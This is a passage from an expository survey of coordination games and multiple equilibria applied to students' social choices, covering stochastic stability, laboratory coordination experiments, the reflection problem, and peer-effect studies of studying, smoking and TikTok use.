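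Oyama and Takahashi (2024) show that the test also works in borderline cases for no-party and all-party, but can fail in those cases for outcomes in between, such as this split. Morris and Ui extend one half of the result to games in which players start with private information, showing that if the right kind of potential exists, the outcome that maximises it is robust. They leave open whether every robust outcome in such games maximises a potential of this kind.

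### Rare mistakes

Another approach can be used to predict where a class will spend most of its time in the long run, without assuming that students have sophisticated beliefs. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied groups whose members usually give a best response to recent behaviour but occasionally make a mistake. The group stays near one equilibrium until enough people happen to make mistakes at once to push it past the tipping point. The equilibria that remain common as mistakes become extremely rare are called stochastically stable.

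In the two-action game, a class of 101 leaves all-party if 41 students stay in by mistake, because the others then see fewer than 60% of their classmates out. To leave no-party, 61 students have to go out by mistake. If each student makes a mistake with a small probability ε, leaving all-party has a probability of order ε⁴¹ and leaving no-party has a probability of order ε⁶¹. The class is therefore far more likely to leave all-party than no-party, so in the long run it nearly always studies.

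The long run may be very long, however. The table shows the average wait if 10% of students make a mistake each week.

| Size of group | Mistakes needed to leave all-party | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave no-party | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 7 years | 7 | 840 years |
| 101 | 41 | 26 trillion years | 61 | 5 × 10³² years |

In a class of 101, this theory does not help predict what students do during a degree, because whichever equilibrium they start in will last beyond the degree. It could help for a small group of friends.

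Change is much faster when students respond only to those around them, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the 101 students live around a ring of rooms and care only about their two neighbours. With one neighbour out, going out is worth 5, so students go out only if both neighbours do. If two students in adjoining rooms stay in by mistake one week, each gives the other a reason to stay in the next week, and the students on either side of them stay in too. The group at home then grows by two a week and includes the whole ring within a year. If everyone is at home and two neighbours go out by mistake, both stay in the next week, because each has only one neighbour who went out.

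Morris and Shin describe a similar spread in which nobody makes mistakes. Suppose students live along a corridor and care what their neighbours do, and those in one stretch of it have an exam the next morning and will study whatever happens. About half the neighbours of the students just outside this stretch are studying, so these students study too, and so do those next to them, until everyone on the corridor studies. But friendships are rarely arranged so evenly, and close-knit groups like the two triangles of friends can stop the spread.

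Models in which students sometimes choose by mistake do not always predict the same equilibrium as global games. In the example where the band plays if more than 45% of the others come, 46 mistakes are enough to leave the no-party equilibrium, but 55 are needed to leave the all-party one. Students therefore go out in the long run, whereas the uniform beliefs in a global game lead them to study.

The result also depends on which mistakes are rare. In 1996 James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that if people make mistakes at different rates in different situations, almost any lasting outcome can prevail. For example, suppose students enjoy all-party so much that they make a mistake there with probability ε² instead of ε. The probability of leaving all-party is then of the order of ε⁸², compared with ε⁶¹ for leaving no-party, so the class nearly always goes out. As in Weinstein and Yildiz's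 argument, a theorist can get either answer by changing a detail that is hard to observe.

If the mistakes come from random changes in how much students value each option, mistakes that reduce a student's payoff more are rarer. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (Betancourt, 2025) studies people who meet at random and decide whether to form links. If the game has a potential, the long-run probability of each network is proportional to the exponential of its potential. The same formula gives the long-run probability of each outcome in the class when one student at a time reconsiders and the random changes follow the distribution in Brock and Durlauf's model. With β = 1, no-party is about 10⁴⁴ times as likely as all-party.

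Betancourt also finds that a small change in incentives can make a large network switch abruptly from sparse to dense. Similarly, when the value of studying in the two-action game rises past 5, long-run turnout drops from nearly everyone to almost nobody, though the class may take far longer than any student's lifetime to switch.

### History and expectations

Over a term or a year, where a class starts may matter more than which equilibrium would prevail in the long run. The starting point determines the outcome unless it is close to the tipping point, in which case the order in which students react can also matter.

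Suppose studying is worth 6.05 and 61 students are out. A student at home would get 6.1 by joining them. Each student who is out has only 60 companions, so gets 6 and would rather have studied. The class ends at all-party if the students at home react first, and at no-party if those who are out do. Neary proves that such starting points are common in supermodular games with two actions. For any two equilibria with one above the other, there is a starting point from which they are the lowest and highest equilibria the group can reach.

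Students' choices also depend on what they expect others to do later. A student who joins a sports club or takes an evening job takes on a habit that lasts for months, so next month's turnout matters as well as today's. Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama studied this kind of choice in 1995. Suppose students get the chance to change their habits at random times, and care about later evenings almost as much as the next one. If everyone who gets the chance switches to going out, the average turnout during the life of a new habit is halfway between today's turnout and 100%.

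From an empty bar, that average is 50%, which makes going out worth 5. Even a student who is sure that everyone else will switch to going out therefore prefers to study, so optimism cannot be self-fulfilling. If turnout is already 20%, the average is 60%, and optimism can be self-fulfilling when turnout starts above 20%. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling from any starting point, because even if everyone goes out today, a student who expects them all to stop faces an average turnout of only 50% and does better to study. So a change in expectations can move the class from all-party to no-party but not back, and the more secure equilibrium is again the risk-dominant one.

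The influence of history depends on how far ahead people look. In a 2015 model by Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson, each generation has to coordinate with the one before and the one after. If people care mainly about matching the previous generation, history determines which norm survives. But a prominent person, whose behaviour all later generations can see, may overturn a bad norm, because the next generation knows that its successors will have seen the same example.

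## What groups do in laboratory coordination games

Different criteria can select different equilibria of the same game, so economists have set payoffs, paid volunteers to play and recorded their choices. Most participants are university students who sit at separate screens, choose without talking, and learn something about the group's choices after each round.

### When the lowest effort counts

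Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium. If everyone chooses 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70, so the equilibrium at 7 is payoff-dominant. But a player who chooses 7 gets only $0.10 if even one other player chooses 1.

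The large groups quickly fell to low effort. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of players reached effort 1 within ten rounds. Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90% of players reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend.

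A player choosing between 7 and 1 gains $0.60 from the higher effort if everyone else chooses 7, and loses $0.60 if anyone chooses 1. With one partner, 7 is the better choice if the partner is at least 50% likely to choose it. With 14 others who decide independently, each must be at least 95% likely to choose it.

Maximising the potential also predicts the fall in effort. In this game the potential is 0.20 times the lowest effort minus 0.10 times the sum of all efforts, so if all n players choose effort e, it equals (0.20 − 0.10n)e. With 15 players this is −1.3e, which is highest at effort 1. With two players it is zero at every common effort, so maximising it does not select among the equilibria, which is consistent with the drift among changing pairs. Payoff dominance predicts what the fixed pairs did, but they had an extra reason to choose high effort, because it might persuade their partner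 to do the same in the next round.

In some sessions, Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the cost of effort for several rounds. By the fifth, 96% of players were choosing 7. Within five rounds of the cost returning, 84% were choosing 1. Effort may have fallen partly because a group of 15 in which each person chooses 7 with probability 0.96 has a 46% chance of including someone who does not. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper had more success in 2006 with groups of four, which often kept their higher effort after a temporary rise in the reward for coordinating had ended.

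### When the median counts

A party is rarely ruined by one absent classmate, so a different experiment is closer to the student games. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, replaced the lowest effort with the median, M. In the main version, groups of nine played for

0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05 × (M − own effort)²

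As before, any common effort is an equilibrium and 7 is payoff-dominant. A player who wanted the best guaranteed payoff would choose 3, which always pays at least $0.50.

Neither rule predicted the outcome. Crawford reports that the first-round median determined where each group ended up, and that all but three groups, which were minor exceptions, converged completely within five or ten rounds. Groups with identical payoffs settled at different levels because their first-round medians happened to differ.

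The theory of stochastic stability counts the mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium, which helps explain the difference between the two experiments. If 15 people all choose 7 in the minimum game, one mistake is enough to lower the minimum, whereas leaving effort 1 takes at least 14 simultaneous mistakes. In the median game, at least four of the nine players must err at once to move the group up from a common effort, and at least five to move it down. A group in the median game is therefore likely to stay at a common effort for much longer than ten rounds. For a new class, this suggests that first-week turnout could matter more than any of the selection criteria.

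### Does group size still matter?

Newer experiments support the finding about group size. In *Coordination games played by children and teenagers*, Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024) had 727 people aged 9 to 18 play a two-action game once. Participants were more likely to choose the action that leads to the better equilibrium when everyone chooses it if groups were smaller, the reward for coordinating was larger, or they expected others to choose it too. Age had no robust effect. The study is useful for a theory about students because most other experiments recruit only adults.

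Even groups of 15 may be too small to represent a year group. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* uses a bank-run game, where each depositor has more reason to withdraw money if others do. When the payoff-dominant action was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not indicate how larger groups would behave. The theory had not predicted this effect of size.

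Small groups do not always reach the better equilibrium either. Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025), in *When less information is good enough*, describe the evidence as mixed for stag hunts, in which players choose between a safe action and a risky one that pays more if others also choose it.

### Testing global games

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups whose members all knew the payoffs with groups whose members each saw a private estimate. They give the details in an earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002). In each of 25 sessions, 15 people chose between a safe action that paid T points and a risky one that paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90, and fewer people were needed when Y was higher. Each private estimate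 was within 10 points of Y.

Participants made ten such choices per round, for eight rounds with T at 20 and eight with T at 50, in either order. Nearly all used a cutoff, taking the risk only when Y or their estimate of it was high enough. In the table, "easy" means five people were enough when Y was 50, and "hard" means eight were. The observed figures are average individual cutoffs in the last four rounds of each stage.

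| Safe payoff and difficulty | Payoff-dominant cutoff | Global-game cutoff for tiny errors | Observed, public information | Equilibrium cutoff with the actual private errors | Observed, private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easy | 20 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| 20, hard | 20 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 50, easy | 50 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| 50, hard | 50 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

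With public information, people took the risk more readily than global-game theory predicts, but less readily than payoff dominance predicts. With private information, they came close to the predicted cutoff when the safe payoff was 20, but took more risk than predicted when it was 50. The easy version had only two sessions for each kind of information, so its averages are less reliable.

The global-game theory did better at predicting changes. Cutoffs rose with the safe payoff. When that payoff was 20, they also rose with the number of people needed, whereas payoff dominance implies that this number makes no difference. But with a safe payoff of 50 and public information, the number needed had almost no effect, although the global-game theory predicted that cutoffs would rise by four points.

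Groups with public information usually settled on a clear cutoff early and kept it. Public information creates several equilibria in this game, so behaviour could have been erratic. Cutoffs were about as predictable across these groups as across groups with private information, which weakens the argument that private errors are needed to explain orderly behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter, players with either kind of information reached the risk-dominant equilibrium. But that game had only five possible payoff levels, which may have hidden a small difference between the two.

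Heinemann and colleagues described the public-information results better by assuming that each player expects every other player to take the risk with probability two thirds. This assumption gave a cutoff within two points of the group's actual cutoff in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for payoff dominance and 18% for the global game. In the two-action game, a student with this belief would value going out at 6.7 and choose it over studying, whereas a global game or risk dominance selects studying. But they chose two thirds to fit their data, and any probability from 0.60 to 0.68 fitted equally well, including 0.60, at which the student would be indifferent between going out and studying.

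People also depart from the theory when they can choose how much to learn about the payoffs. Szkup and Trevino let participants buy more or less accurate estimates. Those who chose accurate estimates set lower cutoffs than predicted, so they took the risk more often, while those who chose inaccurate ones set higher cutoffs. Because participants chose their own level of accuracy, the difference may reflect the kind of person who wants accurate information as well as the information itself.

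### Friendship networks in the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, each player's payoff depends on the whole group. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) made it depend only on the player's neighbours. Staying inactive paid 50 points, and being active paid 33.33 points for each active neighbour, so being active paid more only if at least two neighbours were active. Groups of five played for 40 rounds, and the computer reshuffled players within sets of ten after each round.

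One network was a triangle with an extra person attached to each of two corners. It has an equilibrium in which nobody is active and a better one in which the three members of the triangle are active and get 66.7 points each. A member who is active alone gets nothing. When participants knew the network, three of the four sets of ten mostly played the better equilibrium, and the fourth ended up almost inactive.

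Uncertainty about the network made this much harder. In another treatment, participants knew how many neighbours they had, but there was a 20% chance that the network was one of two others without a triangle. In the last ten rounds, only 4% of those with two neighbours and 15% of those with three were active. Even with a 5% chance, activity declined over time, and half the sets ended up inactive. The better equilibrium existed in all three treatments, so its existence and payoffs did not predict whether people would play it.

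Risk dominance fits these results better than payoff dominance, although it fails when participants know the network. With one more link in each network, participants with two or three neighbours were usually active even when they did not know the network. This counts against a generalised version of risk dominance, which still favours inactivity in these games.

Charness and colleagues also found more activity in networks with more triangles, holding the number of links constant. In one comparison, 71% of the players who should be active in the better equilibrium were active in a network with a triangle, against 64% in a network without one. The difference could be due to the number of people who had to coordinate, which was three in the network with the triangle and four in the other, rather than to close-knit friendship. The evidence is also weak because the comparison uses only four sets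 of ten.

Large groups could also reach the better equilibrium. Charness and colleagues ran three sessions on each of three networks of 20 people. On the sparsest network, which had 20 links, activity fell sharply in two of the three sessions. On both networks with 27 links, about 90% of people with two neighbours were active, as was almost everyone with more than two. Two active neighbours were enough in this game, whereas each player in the minimum game needed everybody else's effort. Group size may therefore matter mainly because it raises the number of people each player depends on.

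More links may not help students as much as they helped these players. In the experiment, an inactive neighbour does not lower a player's payoff. But in the two triangles of friends, students go out if at least 60% of their friends do, so one more friend at home can stop someone from going out.

In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) studied groups whose members all wanted to agree on the correct action but had unreliable information, which they could share only with their neighbours. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links. They had to find out which action was correct, whereas groups in the earlier experiment had to trust others to take a known risk, but in both experiments groups did worse in sparse networks.

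### How large a minority can tip a group?

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reviews research on how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention. In an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, 194 people in ten online groups repeatedly tried to coordinate on a convention. Once about 25% of a group was committed to an alternative, that minority could change the convention. Estimates from other studies range from 3.5% to 40%.

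A critical mass of 25% may be enough to replace one convention with an equally good one because people judge by the few partners they have met recently. If they knew the true shares, they would follow the majority. Suppose everyone outside the committed minority copies whatever most of their last five partners did. If 25% are committed, about 10% of the others will happen to meet mostly committed people and switch. The share using the minority's convention then rises to 33%, 40%, 49% and eventually 100%. If only 15% are committed, it stops just below 20%.

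The 25% figure does not apply directly to the two-action game, where a committed quarter of the class makes going out worth only 2.5 to the others, compared with 6 for studying. According to the review, the model behind the experiment gives 25% only for a particular group size, number of alternatives and number of rounds.

### Friends, long histories and choice of company

Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) measured how close group members felt to one another before they played games in which payoffs depend on the group's lowest effort. More cohesive groups were more likely to reach better equilibria, and a preregistered replication found the same. The main reason seemed to be what members expected of each other, rather than greater concern for each other's payoffs. Experiments with strangers may therefore make coordination look harder than it is for friends, though friends who all expect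 a quiet night could coordinate on that just as well.

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, but a class stays together for years. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* discusses one way more time could help a group stuck at low effort. Its members might occasionally try a higher effort, and over many rounds they are more likely to do so together. But Crawford pointed out that people may also try lower efforts, which would pull the group down. Large groups are also very unlikely to try a high effort all at once. If each person tries one in one round out of ten, a pair will do so together about once in 100 rounds, but a group of 15 only once in 10¹⁵. In experiments with many more rounds, extra time alone has not ended coordination failure, though those rounds still take place in one sitting, without the habits and reputations that students build up over a year.

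In most experiments, participants also cannot leave their group. In a 2016 experiment, Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let people choose whom to play with in a game where payoffs depended on the lowest effort among a player's partners. Even large groups reached high effort, because people could exclude those who contributed little. Students can avoid classmates in the same way, but they may also leave a sociable circle because they prefer to study. A circle may therefore party every week partly because of who joined it and partly because of the equilibrium its members reached.

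## Looking for several equilibria in data on students

The economist Joshua Angrist smoked marijuana throughout the school day as a teenager, and so did most of his friends. Ten years later his youngest brother went to the same high school and smoked much less, as Angrist recalls in *Perils of Peer Effects* (2014). The two cohorts may have been in different equilibria of the same game, but other explanations are possible, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which is right.

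The social multiplier could explain why the two year groups behaved differently, since it can turn a small difference in tastes into a large difference in behaviour around a single equilibrium. Alternatively, something unobserved may have changed between the two year groups, such as the price of marijuana or the head teacher, and friends may have had no influence on one another at all.

The explanations have different consequences for a school that wants to change its students' habits. If there are two stable equilibria, a month-long crackdown could change behaviour permanently. If there is one equilibrium and a multiplier, the effect of a short crackdown fades, but a permanent change in incentives changes behaviour by more than students' individual reactions alone would. Without peer influence, a change in incentives affects only the students who face it.

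### The reflection problem

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that even unlimited data on students and their classes may not separate these explanations. Suppose that a student's hours out, y, depend on the student's own spending money x, the class's average spending money X, and the class's average hours out M:

y = cx + dX + bM

Peer influence is b. The direct effect of having richer classmates is d, which could be positive because they attract more bars to the area, however often they go out themselves. Averaging the equation over the class and solving for M gives

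M = (c + d)X / (1 − b)

Average hours are therefore a fixed multiple of average spending money. Since M and X always move together, a researcher cannot tell which of them a student is responding to. Two very different classes produce exactly the same data:

| | c | d | b | A student's hours | Class average | Social multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With peer influence | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | x + X | 2X | 2 |
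| Without peer influence | 1 | 1 | 0 | x + X | 2X | 1 |

In a third version that also fits the data, neither classmates' money nor their hours matter, but colleges with richer students happen to set less work. Manski called the difficulty of telling such versions apart the reflection problem, because it resembles trying to work out whether a mirror image causes a person's movements or reflects them.

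In the version with peer influence, an extra unit of spending money raises hours by 1 when one student in a large class receives it and by 2 when everyone does. Researchers sometimes estimate the multiplier from this kind of ratio, by comparing differences between groups with differences between individuals. Angrist accepts that peer effects can create such a gap but thinks they should rarely be the first explanation to consider. Measurement error also creates one. If half the variation in recorded spending money within a class is error, the estimated effect on individuals is half the true one. The errors largely cancel out in class averages, so comparing classes gives the full effect, and the ratio is 2 even if no student influences another.

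Data on friendships can help solve the reflection problem, because a friend's friend whom a student has never met can influence that student only through the friend they share. Experiments can also help, and the survey *Identification of Social Interactions* covers them alongside the statistical methods. But solving the reflection problem in a linear model does not reveal multiple equilibria, because a straight best-response line allows only one interior equilibrium.

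### What a curved response adds

In Brock and Durlauf's model of a choice between two actions, the response is S-shaped, so average behaviour is not a fixed multiple of average characteristics. This makes it possible to separate the influence of peers' behaviour from that of their characteristics. But if all the classes in a sample lie on a nearly straight part of the curve, the two influences are almost as hard to separate as in a linear model.

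Multiple equilibria can make peer influence easier to measure. In Brock and Durlauf's model, when βJ is 1.5 and students have no private bias, the two stable equilibria have 93% and 7% of students going out. If two classes of identical students are in different equilibria, a researcher can attribute the whole difference in their choices to what they expect from classmates, and so recover the value of 1.5. Similarly, Bisin and colleagues note that when all schools in their model share the same parameters, they can separate a general taste for the activity from peer influence only if the schools are in at least two different equilibria.

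This works only if nothing else differs between the classes. The same 93% and 7% would arise without peer influence if one class had a strong private bias towards going out and the other an equally strong bias towards studying. A curved response solves the reflection problem, but not the problem of unseen differences between groups.

### Correlated choices as a test

In 2012 the economists Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang proposed a test for multiple equilibria that does not require a particular response curve or a rule for choosing between equilibria. It applies to games in which players have private tastes and choose at the same time. If the tastes are independent, so are the choices within any one equilibrium. But if some groups play one equilibrium and others play another, choices within a group are correlated in the pooled data.

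If half the classes in the example with 93% and 7% are in each equilibrium, 50% of students go out overall. If choices were independent, two randomly chosen classmates would both go out 25% of the time. Instead, both go out 43% of the time, because when one student goes out, the class is probably in the sociable equilibrium. If every class were in that equilibrium, two classmates would both go out 86% of the time (93% of 93%), and their choices would be uncorrelated.

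The sign of the correlation also shows whether one person's choice encourages or discourages the other's. For example, the purchases of the two roommates who share a textbook are negatively correlated, since only one of them buys it. De Paula and Tang applied their method to American radio stations, which have reason to schedule commercial breaks at the same time so that listeners who change station find only more advertisements.

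The test assumes that tastes are independent given observed characteristics, which is doubtful for students. A strict lecturer can keep a whole class at home studying, and sociable students choose one another as friends. Both make students' choices correlated even when there is only one equilibrium. The test can also miss multiple equilibria, because it detects only those that groups in the sample play. If every class stays in, we can't tell from their choices whether all going out was also an equilibrium.

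### A roommate with a video game

Random assignment removes the problem of students choosing similar friends. Berea College in Kentucky pairs first-year students at random unless they ask for a particular roommate. In *The Causal Effect of Studying on Academic Performance*, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner compare students whose roommates brought a video or computer game to college with students whose roommates did not. They follow 210 students who entered in 2001 and filled in up to four 24-hour time diaries during their first semester.

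Students whose roommate brought a game studied about 0.67 hours less per day than other students, in a sample that averaged 3.4 hours. Their grade point average was 0.24 lower on a four-point scale. They played games for about 4.1 hours a week, while the other students played for 0.8. The two groups hardly differed in how often they attended class or how long they slept or partied, so the lower grades probably came from less study.

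This is good evidence that a roommate's circumstances can change how much a student studies. The roommate's game arrived at the start of the year, so the student's later study habits cannot have caused it. But the experiment does not measure complementarity between the roommates' choices, because a game in the room makes studying less attractive even if the roommate who owns it studies as much as anyone.

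If playing together were what mattered, a roommate's game might do more harm to students who had brought their own. Grades fell by 0.28 for these students and by 0.20 for the others, but the difference is not statistically significant. The prediction is also uncertain, because students without a game gain more from access to one.

### Study time among friends

To measure how students respond to one another, researchers need to know how long each student's friends study, which the same survey at Berea recorded. *Social Interactions, Mechanisms, and Equilibrium* (Conley, Mehta and colleagues, 2015) uses this information to estimate a model of study time for 307 first-year students, who had 3.3 friends on average. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2024.

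In the model, studying is less of a burden when friends study too, and students differ in how strongly they respond. The table shows the estimated best responses and the hours two students of the same type would study if they were each other's only friend.

| Student's responsiveness | Daily hours if friends do not study | Extra hours per extra hour by friends | Daily hours if paired with a similar student |
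|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.81 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| 25th percentile | 0.83 | 0.66 | 2.4 |
| Median | 0.84 | 0.74 | 3.2 |
| 75th percentile | 0.85 | 0.82 | 4.7 |

The most responsive student has a slope of 0.95. Two such students would study for about 17 hours a day, so the highest estimates are best not taken literally.

These slopes show strong complementarity, but the model allows only one equilibrium. Conley and colleagues assume that students study a little even if their friends do not, that they never study less when friends study more, and that the response is straight or flattens as friends' hours rise. They also assume that nobody's response exceeds the hours in a day. Such a curve starts above the diagonal and can cross it only once.

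The model allowed a student's response to friends' study time to be a straight line or to flatten, and the estimated response was a straight line. Several equilibria would require the response to become steeper over some range, and the model could not have detected that.

The estimates show how large a social multiplier can be around a single equilibrium. When one student studies an extra hour a day, that student's grade average rises by 0.25 points. If only the student's immediate friends reacted, and only once, the gains to all other students would total 0.19 points. When friends respond to friends throughout the network, these gains total 0.52 points, about 2.7 times as much. In a year group where everyone had the median slope, a change that at first made each student study 12 minutes more a day would eventually raise daily study from 3.2 hours to 4.

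Friends might also study similar hours because studious people befriend each other. To allow for this, just before classes began, the survey asked students how much they had studied in high school and how much they expected to study in college. Conley and colleagues then checked whether students who studied more than the model predicted had friends who also did. The correlation was only 0.017. It rose to 0.208 when they left out the two questions about study habits, so the questions seem to capture most of the sorting that matters.

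The near-zero correlation between friends' errors in this check is also mild evidence against separate study equilibria among friends at Berea. If one circle of friends had settled on long hours and a similar circle on short ones, the model would have predicted too little study for everyone in the first circle and too much for everyone in the second, so friends' errors would have been correlated. The evidence is only mild because the diaries are a noisy record of how long students usually study, and because it does not rule out another equilibrium for the whole year group.

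It is also unclear why students respond to one another. Conley and colleagues show that two explanations, that students want to conform and that studying is less of a burden in company, imply the same best responses. Because they observe grades as well as hours, they can also test whether friends' studying makes a student's own hours more productive, and they find no clear sign that it does. De Giorgi and Pellizzari (2013), in *Understanding Social Interactions*, also use students' performance to distinguish between mechanisms. They derive different predictions for three mechanisms that could make classmates behave alike.

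### Pairs of best friends

A pair of friends is the smallest group that can have two equilibria. Card and Giuliano (2013), in *Peer Effects and Multiple Equilibria in the Risky Behavior of Friends*, study best friends in the Add Health survey. They select friends who had little experience of sex when the survey began and jointly model the two friends' later behaviour, allowing for unobserved differences between teenagers.

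They find that a teenager is almost 5 percentage points more likely to start having sex within a year if their friend also does, compared with a base rate of 11%. The effects on smoking, marijuana use and truancy are similar. Girls respond more strongly than boys. The effects are asymmetric when only one of the two names the other as a friend. A shared background would tend to affect both alike, so this is some evidence that friends really influence each other.

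With an effect of this size, few pairs of friends could have more than one equilibrium. In a simple model, some teenagers would start whatever their friend did, some would never start, and some would start only if their friend did. Suppose the 5 points are the share in the last group. A pair has two equilibria, one where both start and one where neither does, only if both friends are in that group. That would be one pair in 400 (5% of 5%) if friends' inclinations were unrelated, and one in 20 even if best friends were always of the same kind.

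Although the peer effect is large relative to the base rate, the model has only one equilibrium for nearly all pairs. Larger groups could have more than one, since a student may respond to several friends at once, but an estimate for pairs cannot show how those responses add up.

### Smoking in 41 high schools

Bisin and colleagues come closest to measuring multiple equilibria directly. They fit Brock and Durlauf's model to smoking in Add Health high schools with at least 400 students. They treat the share of students who smoke in each school as the share those students expected when they chose whether to smoke. They use those choices to estimate the students' payoffs, then calculate which other equilibria the payoffs allow. Their method doesn't assume a single equilibrium or specify in advance which one each school is in.

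The two-step method is hundreds of times faster than calculating every equilibrium for every possible set of payoffs. It also avoids the error caused by wrongly ruling out an equilibrium. In one test on simulated schools, where the true strength of peer influence was between 1 and 3, wrongly assuming that no school was in the middle equilibrium led to a typical error of 0.75 in the estimate, compared with 0.08 for the two-step method.

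When they calculated the equilibria for 41 schools, 40 had more than one. The table shows three of the schools.

| School | Strength of peer influence (J) | Share who smoked | Equilibria in the estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2.67 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2% and 99.8% |
| 56 | 6.50 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4% and 100% |
| 72 | 0.14 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

According to these estimates, smoking would be about 14 percentage points lower on average if every school were in its lowest equilibrium.

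However, 35 of the 40 schools, including school 56, are in the middle equilibrium, which in this model is a tipping point where a school should not stay for long. If all students at school 56 had the same tastes, the slope of their response at 18.4% would be about 3.9, so one extra smoker in every 100 students would soon lead to about four extra. When Bisin and colleagues simulated the school with students responding to the previous period's smoking, smoking fell to almost zero from any starting share up to about 17% and rose to 100% from any higher share. It is hard to believe that most American high schools were balanced between these extremes when the survey took place.

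The estimates also imply that the smoking rate would be about 70 percentage points higher if students did not care what their classmates did. At school 56, nearly everyone would then smoke. In the model, this strong private desire to smoke is necessary to offset the equally strong influence of a school where most students don't smoke.

A school's smoking rate alone cannot show whether these two large forces exist. With identical students, a rate of 18.4% is consistent with J at 6.5 and a private bias towards smoking of 3.4, which gives three equilibria, or with no peer influence and a bias of 0.7 against smoking, which gives only one. Bisin and colleagues can distinguish between these cases only because they assume that the constant part of the taste for smoking is the same in every school, while the strength of peer influence varies. If schools differ in some unobserved way, such as local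 attitudes to smoking, the estimated school-wide peer influence may partly reflect those differences, as they acknowledge.

Another version of their model gives every school the same parameters and separates the influence of friends from that of the rest of the school. The estimates are 0.83 for friends and 0.72 for the school. When everyone's behaviour changes together, the two influences add up to 1.54, which is strong enough for several equilibria. But in a school of identical students where 18.4% smoked, the slope would be about 0.93, so the school would be in a stable equilibrium instead of at a tipping point. Whether a typical school is stable therefore depends on which parameters the researchers allow to vary between schools.

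The finding that students are more likely to smoke if their friends do is more secure. Bisin and colleagues estimated the model separately for each school and found that friends had a positive and statistically significant influence in all of them. Part of this estimated influence may reflect smokers choosing other smokers as friends, which they set aside. Their preliminary work on how friendships form suggested that accounting for this would not reduce the estimates by much.

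Their simulations also show that judging a policy without knowing the equilibrium can be misleading. Weakening peer influence by 3% at school 41 raises smoking in the low equilibrium from 5.9% to 9.1%, because students feel less pressure not to smoke. Weakening it by 5% removes the low equilibrium, and nearly everyone smokes. At school 56, weakening it by 10% lowers the middle equilibrium from 18.4% to 13%. Because the middle equilibrium is a tipping point, a school that was at 18.4% would now be above it and smoking would rise towards 100%, even though the fall in the equilibrium looks like a success.

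Similarly, the *Party On* estimates and the peer effects found by Boucher and colleagues and by Volpe suggest that students' choices may reinforce one another, but they do not establish that the other conditions for several equilibria hold.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Even when researchers know that students join an activity because others have joined, they may not know whether the students are glad it exists. In a 2023 study of social media, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok and Instagram for four weeks. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

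Products are usually valued by what people would need to be paid to give them up, and by that measure TikTok is worth $59 to each student. But answers to the second question show that the average user would prefer a campus without it. Much of the $59 compensates for being the only person missing out, which happens only because everyone else is on TikTok.

The noisy party in the two-action game has the same pattern. A student gets 5 if everyone goes out, 1 if she stays in alone and 6 if everyone stays in. She would therefore need a payment of 4 to stay in alone, but would pay 1 for the whole class to stay in. So students may fill a bar even though they would be better off if it closed.

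These amounts do not show that everybody quitting is an equilibrium. That depends on whether a student would want to return after the others had left. The game in which students play loud music in their rooms gives the same signs for the first two amounts, but has no second equilibrium:

| | Payment needed to stop alone | Would pay for everyone to stop | Gain from resuming alone | Is everyone stopping an equilibrium? |
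|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy party | 4 | 1 | −6 | yes |
| Loud music | 1 | 4 | 1 | no |
| TikTok | $59 | $28 | G | only if G is zero or less |

TikTok use is complementary if G, a student's gain from it once the others have left, is below $59. A second equilibrium requires G to be zero or less. If G were $30, students would reinforce one another's use and would all prefer to quit together, but each would return as soon as an agreement to stay away ended. This could well happen with TikTok, because students can still watch strangers' videos after their classmates leave. An evening at a bar is probably more like the noisy party, because students gain little from an empty bar.

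Temporarily stopping parties could distinguish the two cases. If a whole class gave up parties for a month and then had every opportunity to resume, students would keep staying in if having no parties was an equilibrium and go back to partying if it was not. With a single stable equilibrium and a slope of 0.74 (the median at Berea), only about 5% of a temporary change would remain after ten rounds of responses.

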